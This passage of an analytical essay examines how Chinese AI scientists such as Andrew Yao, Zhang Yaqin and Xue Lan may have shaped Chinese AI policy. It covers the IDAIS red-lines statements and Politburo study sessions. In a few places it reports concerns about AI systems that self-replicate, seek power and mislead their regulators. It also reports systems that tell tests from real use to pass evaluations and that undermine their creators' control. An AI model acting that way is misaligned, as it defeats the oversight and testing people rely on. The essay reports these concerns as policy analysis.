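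Ling reports in *Xi acclaims AI expert Andrew Yao who renounced US citizenship after return* that Yao gave up his American citizenship after returning to China. He is an academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the dean of two Tsinghua bodies, one for interdisciplinary information sciences and one for AI. He is also part of CnAISDA, the network that represents China among foreign AI safety institutes. These positions bring him close to the state, but none is a government office.

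Zhang was an executive at Microsoft and then president of Baidu, and he later founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The Chinese Academy of Engineering has made him a foreign member, a category for people who are not Chinese citizens. His entry on the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page lists posts at Tsinghua and Baidu and no government position. The entry is short and may be incomplete, but none of the posts it lists would give Zhang the regular dealings with Party officials that Millionshchikov had.

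Soviet leaders tolerated Kurchatov and Sakharov because they needed the two men to build bombs. The Chinese state does not depend on Yao or Zhang in that way for its next AI model. Their standing comes from their reputations and from the people they have taught or employed, many of whom now work in the companies that any restraint on AI would have to cover. Sheehan adds that academics usually fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, and that Chinese business leaders are less eager or able than American ones to shape public debate.

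### The first meeting and the *Science* paper

The first dialogue took place on 31 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Yao and Zhang convened it with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Chinese computer scientists Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang HongJiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also signed the statement. The signatories called for coordinated global action to keep uncontrolled development of the most advanced AI from posing unacceptable risks to humanity.

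That month Yao had also put his name to the paper "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which *Science* published in May 2024. His co-authors included Bengio, Xue Lan and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. The paper warned of large-scale misuse and "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems", and said that unchecked progress could end in the extinction of humanity. It set out the technical research needed for safety and asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on that research.

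### Five red lines

The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced the most specific demands. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants proposed five things that no AI system should do:

1. Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability.
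2. Take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
3. Substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. Carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines.

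The other four lines depend on the fifth, because regulators would learn about a system mainly by testing it. If the system can tell a test from real use, it can behave well in the test and pass. In the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI models had begun to make this distinction more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

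To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted each country to register AI models and training runs above a certain size or level of ability. National regulators would then apply the same requirements in every country. International auditors would check whether each country's rules met the standard, and companies from a country that failed would lose access to foreign markets. This would work only if the largest markets took part, above all the United States and China. The signatories also repeated the demand that developers and public funders spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

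The Beijing statement is weakest on measurement, because no unit exists for power that an AI system has "unduly" acquired. In 1958 the experts at Geneva disagreed about how small an explosion their stations could detect, but they all measured it in kilotons. The Beijing signatories recognised this problem and asked for tests that would make the lines precise before any system came close to crossing them. They wanted developers to bear the burden of proof.

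The signatories opened their statement by writing that coordination among scientists and governments had helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. The Soviet record only partly supports this. Scientists helped with particular problems such as monitoring test sites, but leaders usually accepted their advice when they had to give up little to follow it.

Hinton, Fu Ying and Xue Lan signed in Beijing, as did several people from Chinese companies, including Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. That May, according to Sheehan, Zhipu became the first Chinese developer to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that companies made at a summit in Seoul. The summit would have offered Zhipu good publicity in any case, so the Beijing meeting may not have led it to join. Still, company signatories allow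 the dialogues to affect Chinese AI without going through the leadership, an option Soviet physicists never had in their own field.

### Venice and Shanghai

Yao and Zhang both signed the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the IDAIS meeting in Venice on 5–8 September 2024. The signatories described AI safety as a "global public good", something that benefits every country whichever one pays for it. Their three main requests were for international agreements and institutions to prepare for AI emergencies, a framework under which developers would have to show that their systems were safe, and research into verification so that one country could check another's claims.

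The phrase "global public good" had appeared in China before the Venice statement. In July 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-affiliated institute, and a group of policy advisers published the report "AI Safety as Global Public Goods". Xue Lan, its lead drafter, then signed the Venice statement. If the phrase later appears in a Chinese government document, it would not necessarily have come from the foreign scientists, who may have learned it from their Chinese colleagues.

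The fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, dealt with deception by AI systems. The signatories claimed, with examples, that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked governments to require safety tests before and after release and to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate this. They also wanted researchers to design systems that are safe from the start.

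The Shanghai statement brought the group a little nearer to the shared tests of validity that Haas's definition requires, because an experiment is easier to dispute than a prediction about extinction. It also drew in people closer to the state. A copy of the dialogues' website, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists Yao and Zhang along with two signatories from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry.

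### London and the threat from outsiders

Yao and Zhang met Bengio, Russell and others again at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that both men signed the resulting declaration. Earlier statements had focused on AI systems that escape human control. This one was mostly about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals who use AI to attack computer networks or make pathogens, and it mentioned loss of control only as a later danger.

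The signatories expected that within a year people with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. By their account, the best AI systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. AI capabilities in biology were advancing more slowly. AI systems had overtaken experts with doctorates at planning and troubleshooting laboratory work, and by mid-2025 they could help untrained people with some of the steps.

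To deal with the cyber threat, the signatories proposed that governments and developers agree on a level of ability above which a model must be tested and its release delayed. During the delay, the developer would give the model to trusted defenders, such as the engineers who maintain an operating system, who would repair the weaknesses it found before anyone else could use it. The signatories wanted a legal compact because they did not think voluntary promises were enough.

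The signatories thought delay was especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer cannot recall such a model, and users can often get round its safeguards. For biology, they therefore suggested filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. They also wanted every company that makes custom DNA to screen its customers' orders.

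Yao and Zhang were asking for a delay in releasing open models, which would put China at some disadvantage. The Chinese company DeepSeek had openly released its R1 model, which shook financial markets in January 2025, and China's leaders celebrated by inviting the company's chief executive to meet them.

In other respects the London statement suits both governments. It asks them to protect power grids and hospitals, share information about threats and build their own capacity to test AI systems. It does not ask either of them to stop using AI for its own cyber operations. The report that Chinese experts wrote with the Carnegie Endowment had touched on that subject without making progress. The two governments can agree more easily on defending against attackers who belong to neither state than on limiting their own operations.

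The agreement is also a little looser than it looks, because the English and Chinese versions of the statement differ. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) includes both. In the English, trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at risk; in the Chinese, it is hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. That may be a slip, but the difference in how they define a "non-state actor" matters more. The English definition covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental bodies with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese covers anyone who acts without a government's authorisation. Criminals doing work for an intelligence service could therefore be non-state actors under the English definition but not under the Chinese one.

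Even so, Chinese readers could read the whole text on a university website, while Soviet readers had no such access to Sakharov's popular article on fallout.

### Advisers to the International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned Bengio to lead a scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yao and Zhang were both senior advisers to its first version, in May 2024, and to the February 2026 edition. Zhang also advised on the January 2025 edition, while Zeng Yi sat on a separate panel of members nominated by governments and international bodies.

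Senior advisers comment on a late draft, and the writers use the comments where they think fit. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of anyone in the advisory groups. So Yao and Zhang's names on the report are weaker evidence of their opinions than their signatures on the red lines.

The report also gives Chinese officials evidence that scientists from many countries have reviewed, and they can read it without endorsing anybody's proposal. It is cautious about the pace of AI progress, the question that divides experts most. Its forecast is that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its present pace or accelerate dramatically.

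*Singapore Consensus 2026*, a Singapore AI Safety Institute document from July 2026, sets out research priorities. Yao and Zhang also sat together on its steering committee, with Bengio, Russell, Xue Lan and Chris Meserole, who had helped start Fu Ying's dialogue with Brookings. The document's topics include how to interrupt a system while it is running and how to keep several AI systems stable when they interact. Scientists from rival states can work on these engineering questions without first agreeing how likely a catastrophe is.

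### What Yao has told Chinese audiences

Yao has also warned about AI inside China. He began to mention AI safety in public talks around 2020, and did so more often and more urgently from 2023. He was bluntest in July 2024 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the country's most prominent annual AI gathering. He told the audience that people had found a way to create "a new species" many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

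Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, take these words from a recording of the opening ceremony, where Li Qiang, the premier, also spoke. Li may not have been listening, but Yao said this at a state event to promote Chinese AI, and he kept his posts afterwards. Zhang took part in a forum on the safety of advanced AI at the same conference, according to Concordia AI, the Beijing-based group that organised the forum.

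A year later Yao sounded milder. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reports that he said several experts think AI may become smarter than people and hard to control. He added that everyone could have a better life if safety was governed well, and he praised Shanghai as a place to develop it. He may have become less worried, or thought that officials would respond better to an opportunity for their city than to talk of elimination. He signed the Shanghai statement that same summer, which suggests that he was still worried and had changed his tone for the officials.

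Other Chinese scientists do not share his urgency. At the 2024 conference Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University and the director of a major AI laboratory, described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility. Yet in 2021 he and his co-authors wrote that an AI system able to improve itself repeatedly would lead to catastrophe unless people prepared countermeasures. But someone who thinks the danger is far off has less reason to slow anything down now. In 2024 Gao was the only scientist who had lectured the Politburo on AI, so its members had heard about the subject from him and not from Yao.

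The Chinese signatories are also unrepresentative because most work at a handful of universities and institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and because the organisers invited people who were willing to discuss extreme risks. Sheehan found that China's leading AI companies had published relatively little safety research, unlike American ones. Scientists who say little about extreme risks provide few statements to quote, so a list of public statements will make Chinese scientists look more alarmed than they are.

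### Meetings with officials

The dialogues have let foreign scientists address Chinese officials directly. On the second day in Beijing, the participants presented the red lines to senior officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an announcement from the organisers' side, describes the officials as enthusiastic. In Shanghai in 2025, the scientists again presented their statement to senior officials and executives. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Hinton also discussed AI safety privately with government officials that month.

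The organisers do not name the officials or their ministries, so "senior officials" in Beijing could mean a vice minister who drafts regulations or the head of an office that receives foreign visitors. By contrast, historians know who most of the men in the back row were at the Moscow meeting of December 1967, and which bodies they came from. The Beijing officials' enthusiasm is also hard to interpret, because an official who meets a Nobel laureate has good reason to be polite.

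Zhang claimed more in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, an announcement of the Venice statement. He said that many governments, "including China", had used the results of the dialogues as a source for their policies and regulations. He named no cases, though he may know of some. As a founder of the dialogues, he had reason to judge their influence generously, as Millionshchikov had when he wrote about Pugwash.

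### Xi's letter

Xi Jinping wrote to Yao on 11 June 2024, three months after the red lines statement. Foreign accounts of Yao often cite the letter as a sign of his influence.

Yao had written to Xi first. According to Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024), he described his twenty years of teaching and research at Tsinghua and his determination to contribute to "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", one of Xi's slogans. Xinhua gave only this summary, which doesn't mention the dangers of AI, so it is unclear whether Yao raised them.

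Xi's reply, which a Chinese university reposted as *习近平给中国科学院院士、清华大学教授姚期智的回信* (2024), is a few sentences long and does not mention AI or its risks. Xi praised Yao for his patriotic service and his results in teaching and research. He asked Yao to keep exploring ways for China to train innovative people itself, to bring disciplines together, and to help the country become self-reliant in science and technology.

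If anything, the request conflicts with Yao's warnings. China wants to train its own scientists partly so that it can develop AI without American help, and the Yao Class has produced founders of companies that do so. Yao's response echoed the request. *President's reply seen as great honor for academic* (Zhao, 2024) reports that he called himself "extremely excited" and promised to keep nurturing talent and promoting work across disciplines.

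The letter does show that Yao's warnings had not put him out of favour. Xi is unlikely to have honoured him publicly if the leadership had objected to the Beijing statement. The letter also makes Yao harder to attack and may make it easier for a cautious official to invite him. But a leader's praise for a scientist's work is very weak evidence of what he will do with the scientist's advice. Stalin's only letter to Kapitsa was also friendly, and Kapitsa lost his institute within five months.

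### What the state permits

Yao and Zhang both work for Tsinghua, a university that the Party oversees. University presidents in China are generally Party officials, as Singer and colleagues point out, and this keeps research priorities in line with national ones. A president who disliked the dialogues could make them awkward for Tsinghua's staff without formally banning them. So far the university has supported them. It announced the London statement in two languages, and in March 2026 its College of AI received a delegation from the Safe AI Forum, the foreign organisation that runs the dialogues. The Shanghai AI Laboratory helped host the 2025 meeting.

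This support lets the scientists take part without risk, but it also means that a foreigner cannot easily tell their private views from what their employers will accept. The same difficulty arose with Soviet delegates at Pugwash. It is smaller here, because Yao's remark about a new species went well beyond official language, and Soviet delegates in the 1960s said nothing like it in public. The joint statements are less revealing, since none of their main demands singles out a Chinese policy for criticism, though none singles out an American one either.

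None of the five meetings took place in the United States; three were in Europe and two in China. Suspicion between the American and Chinese governments may well have influenced the choice of location, and it would affect participants from both countries. Singer and colleagues describe hawkish attitudes in both countries as an obstacle to cooperation on AI safety. The dialogues can continue only while both governments are willing to let their scientists meet, so a change of attitude in either government could end them.

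### Whose words the leaders used

Some official Chinese language resembles that of the joint statements. In October 2023, Xi presented a Global AI Governance Initiative, which included a call to keep AI always under human control. He presented it some days before the Ditchley Park meeting, so the call cannot have come from that meeting. An expert committee of the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, had used almost the same words in September 2021.

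A better candidate is the Third Plenum of July 2024, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee that set economic and social policy for the next five years. Four months after the Beijing statement, the plenum called for a system to supervise the safety of AI. The call appears in a section on public safety, near measures on disasters, food and drugs, and dangerous biological agents. Sheehan takes this placement to mean that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind.

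The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, which makes the comparison harder. A scientist who uses it may be thinking of a system that disobeys its designers, while a Party official may be thinking of foreign hackers or forbidden political content. The official explanation of the plenum's decision mentioned jobs, privacy and "norms of international relations", but not loss of control. A later article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, did call for research to keep large general-purpose models safe and controllable.

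At the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi said more explicitly that China must keep refining its measures to prevent loss of control. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to cooperate on AI risk. Xi's statement is close to what Yao, Zhang and their foreign colleagues had been writing since 2023, but by 2026 he could have taken the idea from many people, including other Chinese experts who had spoken to the Politburo directly.

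China's leaders also had their own reasons to adopt such language. They worried that other countries would write the rules for AI without them, and joining safety discussions was a way to be included. They have also long wanted AI that is "controllable", by which they often meant controlled by the Chinese state. They could have both motives without believing Yao's warning, and neither motive would lead them to accept the more burdensome demands in the statements. No published Chinese decision commits a third of the state's AI research money to safety or submits Chinese regulation to an international audit.

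## Xue Lan and the experts who brief China's leaders

Xue Lan signed the Beijing red lines and the Venice statement. He is a policy scholar rather than an AI scientist, and studies how governments manage science, technology and crises. He earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University and joined Tsinghua in 1996. He is now dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College and directs the university's institute on the international governance of AI. Official sources document more work for the Chinese state by Xue than by Yao or Zhang.

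### Counsellor and committee chair

Xue's access comes from his appointments, and Tsinghua's biography of him does not call him an academician. He is a counsellor to the State Council and chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. He also sits on the standing committee of the China Association for Science and Technology and helps convene the group that reviews public administration for the State Council's degrees committee. SCAI's *Lan XUE* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government site, also lists him as a member of a national committee for strategic consultation.

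Xue's post as counsellor is probably his most direct route to the leadership. The government does not routinely publish its counsellors' proposals, so outsiders cannot tell how often he has written about AI or whether anyone acted on his advice.

His committee's work is public. The science ministry set the committee up in 2019, two years after the State Council published a national plan for AI. In June 2019 the committee issued eight principles for responsible AI, which include respecting privacy and keeping AI safe and controllable. The principles are so broad that almost any developer could claim to follow them. Under the committee's more specific ethical norms of September 2021, people should be free to refuse an AI service and able to stop a system at any time, and AI must always remain under human control.

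Xi may have taken the similar wording in his Global AI Governance Initiative from the committee, but the leadership had talked about control before the committee existed. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI point this out in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments published at Stanford. At its 2018 session on AI, the Politburo had already called for the technology to be "safe, reliable, and controllable".

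Xue's committee could declare that people must be able to stop an AI system, but neither of its texts carries penalties, and the ministry behind them soon lost influence. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) describes how the Cyberspace Administration, which polices online content, became the dominant regulator of AI after 2020. Its binding rules for companies covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and their main purpose was to protect the Party's control of information.

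Experts had a clearer effect on the rules for generative AI in 2023. That April the Cyberspace Administration published a draft that would have required all training data and everything a model produced to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. Chinese scholars proposed specific changes at roundtables and in articles, while Baidu and other companies quietly lobbied for similar ones. The final version, published in July, reflected many of these suggestions. Outsiders can trace the effect because the agency published both versions. But the government already had reason to loosen the rules as the experts asked, because growth was weak and it wanted Chinese companies to catch up with ChatGPT.

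### How a study session works

Experts lecture to China's Politburo at group study sessions. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, published an anonymous account of how these sessions work. Hu Jintao established the present format soon after he became general secretary in 2002. The general secretary chooses the subjects. Party officials then choose a lecturer and work with him on the text until it fits the leader's priorities. A lecturer may go through as many as three dress rehearsals, and a professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 said he prepared for more than three months.

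The session lasts about two hours and is usually held in the afternoon, after a full Politburo meeting the same day. The lecturer speaks for most of it and makes suggestions, the members discuss the lecture, and the general secretary closes with a speech. Xinhua then publishes a summary. *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, gives the summary of the April 2025 session on AI. The summary has one sentence on the lecture and six paragraphs on Xi's closing speech.

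Officials treat the speech as guidance. In 2021, for example, the industry ministry quoted Xi's remarks from a 2019 session in its guidance on blockchain. A session can also come before more drastic action. One on the governance of the armed forces, in July 2023, preceded the removal of nine generals that December.

ChinaTalk concludes that the sessions mostly settle and broadcast what the leader already thinks, and seldom introduce new policy. But Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing for DigiChina, calls them important opportunities for experts to inform senior leaders. The long preparation supports ChinaTalk's view, since a lecturer who has rehearsed his text with Party officials is unlikely to surprise the general secretary. Velikhov could stay behind after a Politburo meeting and ask Gorbachev what to do about the American seismologists, but nobody has described a Chinese lecturer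 doing anything similar.

The Party also chooses many of the lecturers from its own ranks. A table on the Party's news site lists 24 sessions between October 2022 and April 2026. Politburo members gave the talks at four of them. Of the other twenty lecturers, eight held university posts and twelve worked for the Party, the armed forces, ministries or state research institutes. A scholar like Xue therefore competes for the leaders' attention with officials who already work for them.

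### Xue's three lectures

The Tsinghua SDG Institute, which Xue co-directs, reported that his lecture on 29 November 2019 was his third to the Politburo, after others in 2003 and 2011. Official sources confirm all three lectures, none of which was about AI.

According to Tsinghua University (2011), Xue lectured at the 2003 session with Wang Enge, the director of a physics institute, and Zeng Guang, the chief expert of China's disease control centre. They spoke about trends in science and technology and how technology could help defeat SARS. Zeng later recalled that they lectured on 28 April in Zhongnanhai, the leaders' compound in Beijing, when the SARS epidemic was at its height.

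Haas expected experts to matter most in this situation, when leaders face an unfamiliar danger in the middle of a crisis. But CCTV's *Chronology of China's fight against SARS since April 20 (10)* (2003) dates the start of the fight to eight days before the lecture, so the lecturers did not start the campaign, though they may have improved it. Hu used the session to urge solidarity and reliance on science.

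In 2011 Xue and Feng Fei of the State Council's research centre lectured to the Politburo on strategic emerging industries, the sectors that the government wanted to develop next. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, organised the session. Xue said that its departments gave his team "plenty of materials and guidances". He was an outside scholar, but he was explaining an industrial policy with material from the agency that would help carry it out.

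Experts can also influence officials while preparing a lecture. Xue's team held several discussions with officials and experts beforehand, and some of those officials later wrote detailed policy. A suggestion left out of the final text could still have affected their work. A similar audience sat in the back row at Millionshchikov's 1967 meeting. If Xue changed anyone's mind in 2011, I suspect he did it in the earlier discussions rather than during the two hours with the Politburo.

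The 2019 lecture was on emergency management, or how a state prevents and responds to disasters. Xue was well qualified, as Tsinghua's emergency management research base names him as its chief expert. When the Politburo heard another lecture on disasters in April 2026, the lecturer came from an institute of the emergency management ministry.

The three invitations, spread over sixteen years, show that two general secretaries were willing to have Xue address the leadership. No record shows as much for Yao or Zhang. The invitations are not evidence, however, that Xue has ever spoken to the Politburo about AI.

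### Gao Wen, Zheng Nanning and Zhou Bowen

Three other men have given lectures on AI to China's top leaders. Gao Wen, a Peking University professor and an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, addressed the Politburo on 31 October 2018. He also directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which ChinaTalk describes as associated with the military.

Gao co-wrote the 2021 paper that warned of catastrophe from self-improving AI. The paper names three sources of danger: models that people cannot interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "consciousness" that people cannot control. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* criticizes the argument as muddled. In one passage, consciousness seems to mean a humanlike ability to learn from few examples, which the paper says should be encouraged, and in another it is what lets a system escape control. The paper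 also proposes evolving human values in software and soon afterwards says that this would be extremely difficult.

ChinaTalk cites the paper as a sign that Xi picks experts who worry about AI. But Gao lectured three years before he published it, so the Party cannot have chosen him because of it. It is also unclear how much of his lecture concerned risk. The Politburo invited him a year after the national AI plan came out, and ChinaTalk presumes the session was meant to explain how officials should carry it out.

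Zheng Nanning, who lectured on 25 April 2025, is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University and an academician of engineering. He works on computer vision, the automatic interpretation of images, and on robots that act in an uncertain physical world. Earlier he was a chief scientist in the 863 programme and served on the state's first expert committee on information technology. He has called AI a double-edged sword, noted that technology has caused disasters before, and asked for help from philosophy and law in dealing with AI's risks. He doesn't want scientists to exaggerate progress or play it down.

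That position is sensible but much less specific than the red lines. Zheng has listed three great challenges for the field, the last of which is to give machines self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own behaviour. In the remarks that ChinaTalk collected, he treats this as a research goal, although many people who fear losing control of AI would consider such a machine dangerous.

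Specialists disagree about what Zheng's selection meant. ChinaTalk places both Gao and Zheng closer to Bengio and Hinton than to scientists who dismiss extreme risks. In DigiChina's collection, Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted that Zheng does not work on the kinds of AI now advancing fastest, and that the summary mentions neither large language models nor artificial general intelligence. She took both as signs that the Politburo had no special interest in these developments. Toner's reading seems better to me on Zheng himself, because his recorded warnings are so general that hardly anyone would dispute them. It is less convincing about the leadership as a whole because, as she acknowledges, the government was already regulating generative AI.

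Zhou Bowen has said the most about safety. He worked at IBM in the United States for more than a decade, ran AI research at the online retailer JD.com, and now directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. He argues for what he calls the "AI-45° Law", which holds that on a graph of AI capability against safety, progress should follow the diagonal, so that neither gets ahead. He thinks capability is now well ahead. He also wants developers to make safety part of a system's design from the beginning.

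The laboratory has put resources behind this. Logogram credits it with much of China's best work on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities. But the author is less impressed by SafeWork-R1, the model meant to demonstrate safety by design. Its developers first trained it on worked examples of reasoning, then rewarded it for answers that a program could check. Other leading developers train their models in much the same way. Nobody has a common unit for capability and safety, so a developer can also draw the diagonal wherever it likes.

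Zhou lectured to the State Council, not the Politburo, on 11 February 2026. ECNS, a state news service, reports that the premier, Li Qiang, presided and that the vice premiers Ding Xuexiang and Zhang Guoqing joined the discussion. All three are Politburo members, so Zhou did reach part of that body. The subject was the "AI+" initiative, a campaign to spread AI through the economy. In a Hong Kong news agency's account, most of Li's remarks concern algorithms, data, computing power and commercial use. In the one sentence on safety, he calls for better laws, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines, the same four things Xi had listed the previous April.

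The Party therefore invited a leading safety researcher to talk about deployment, not safety. He may have raised safety anyway, but nothing published from the session shows whether he did.

The Politburo does not seem to have held another study session on AI. In January 2026 it heard Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, whose colleagues had signed the Shanghai statement. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) gives his subject as future industries, which the government defines broadly enough to include AI-driven robots. Another session, just before Army Day on 1 August, was apparently about the armed forces. At an ordinary meeting on 30 July, the Politburo called for more work on "AI+" and a better system for governing AI, according to *People's Daily*. That October the State Council discussed "AI+" again and said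 officials should strengthen risk assessment and hold the "bottom line" of AI safety, as Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线* reports.

### Early warning and emergency response

The April 2025 summary contains Xi's strongest statement on AI risk up to then. He said AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Wagner and Zhou note that no Chinese leader had called the risks unprecedented before, and that documents of this kind usually give safety a sentence or two rather than a paragraph.

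ChinaTalk's author thought that the ideas of Yao and Xue were clearly finding resonance at the top of the Party. The best evidence was a resemblance to documents that CnAISDA had handed out in Paris two months earlier, which mentioned early warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. But similar language had been in official use for years:

- In November 2019, at the session where Xue lectured, Xi called for better risk assessment, monitoring and early warning, and for stronger emergency plans. The official summary shows that he was talking about natural disasters, mines, dangerous chemicals, roads and fires.
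- In September 2021 the ethical norms from Xue's committee referred to similar mechanisms for AI.
- In February 2025 the government revised its national emergency plan, which also refers to such mechanisms.

Wagner and Zhou cite the last two as precedents for Xi's words. Together with the 2019 summary, these precedents make China's own practice of emergency management the most likely source. Officials who had just revised the emergency plan did not need a foreign scientist or a new AI safety network to suggest early warning to them.

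Xue could still have played a part. He lectured at the 2019 session and chaired the committee that applied similar ideas to AI in 2021, and no one else is known to have been involved in both. As an expert in crisis management with that role, he would have been well placed to propose that the state watch for dangers from AI as it does for floods and chemical accidents. But he may also have taken the vocabulary from the officials who prepared his lecture. The text of the lecture would help settle this, but the Party has not published it.

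Xi's paragraph names the three systems but leaves out what the scientists had added to this vocabulary, a description of what the systems should look for. An early warning system for floods depends on a gauge in the river, a water level at which officials must act, and people with the authority to order an evacuation. The equivalent for AI would be a test of some dangerous ability, a score at which the developer has to report or stop, and a regulator able to halt a release. The red lines and the CnAISDA documents at least specify what to test for.

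Other officials have since used the same words for quite different dangers. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that China should monitor AI risks and give early warning of them. World Journal's *中國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」* summarises his six threats. The first is that hostile forces will use fake videos and automated accounts to spread political rumours. The others are cyberattacks, the theft of secrets, foreign domination of the technology, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare. He does not include loss of control, and his first remedy is to uphold the Party's leadership.

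### An international public good

The April 2025 summary also says that AI can be an "international public good" that benefits humanity. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in DigiChina's collection that Xi had borrowed the term directly from international statements such as the one from Venice. If he was right, the idea passed from a report that Xue drafted to a meeting with foreign scientists and then to Xi within nine months.

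The dates fit, and scholars who work closely with Xue also used "global public good" in an Oxford University paper. ChinaTalk's author thinks it plausible that this influenced Xi's language, but notes two differences in the Chinese that make the match much weaker.

The Venice signatories called AI safety a public good, whereas Xi used the term for AI itself. The difference matters because countries can benefit from a public good without paying for it. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and saves each of five countries $4 billion. Together they save $20 billion, twice the cost, but a country that pays for the measure alone gets back only $4 billion. Each will wait for another to act unless they agree to share the cost, which is the argument for international agreements on AI safety.

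It does not apply in the same way to AI itself. When DeepSeek lets anyone download a model for free, one more user takes nothing from the others, so the model is somewhat like a public good. But China needs no treaty to release it, and gains customers and influence by doing so. Xi's next sentences are about helping the Global South build its technological abilities and closing the gap between countries with and without AI. ChinaTalk reads the whole passage as an offer to spread Chinese AI abroad, with common rules that would make it easier for other countries to adopt. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher writing for DigiChina, also connects the phrase with support for poorer countries.

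The phrases also differ in their adjective. The scientists used *quanqiu* (global), while Xi used *guoji* (international). Xinhua's English report translated Xi's word as "global", which made the two phrases look identical to foreign readers. Without that match, there is less evidence that Xi borrowed the scientists' phrase. ChinaTalk takes Xi's choice of word to mean that China would offer its AI to countries on terms it negotiates with them, but that may be reading too much into one word.

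Xi had used the same Chinese words for "international public good" earlier, in his October 2022 report to the Party congress, to describe the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. By 2025 this was ordinary diplomatic language for something China offers to other countries. Whoever drafted the speech on AI could have taken the phrase from there, and the speech uses it in a sense much closer to that one than to the Venice statement's.

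The claim that Xue influenced this passage is therefore weak. At most, his report may have made the phrase more familiar to people who write about AI, and the leadership then used it for its own purpose. Molotov did something similar in 1954, when he took the technical arguments he liked from the physicists' article and left out their warning.

Later policy fits the reading that Xi meant sharing the benefits of AI on China's terms. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including some for large models and for agents, to its list of restricted exports. Technology that developers have already published in open-source releases or scientific papers would be exempt. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the ministry justified the plan partly by the danger that non-state actors could obtain the technology. The London signatories had the same main worry in April, but they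 asked governments for a common legal compact, while China would draw up this list by itself.

### Company founders as rival advisers

Scholars also compete for leaders' attention with the people who build AI systems. In early 2025 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, met both the premier and Xi. Singer and Sheehan write that such attention gives company leaders a chance to influence top policymakers directly. A founder can tell them which chips his engineers lack or how much a proposed rule would delay a product, things no professor knows at first hand.

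DeepSeek may also have been the reason for the April 2025 session. ChinaTalk suggests that if officials began preparing in January, when the company's success caught the leaders' attention, a few months of work would have them ready by late April. Most of Xi's speech concerned subjects that matter to founders, such as chips, software, data, computing power and skilled staff. He did not need Liang to tell him about chips, because the United States had restricted their sale to China since 2022. But if this account is right, a company's product put AI on the Politburo's agenda, and the paragraph on risk appeared in a speech that was mainly about catching up.

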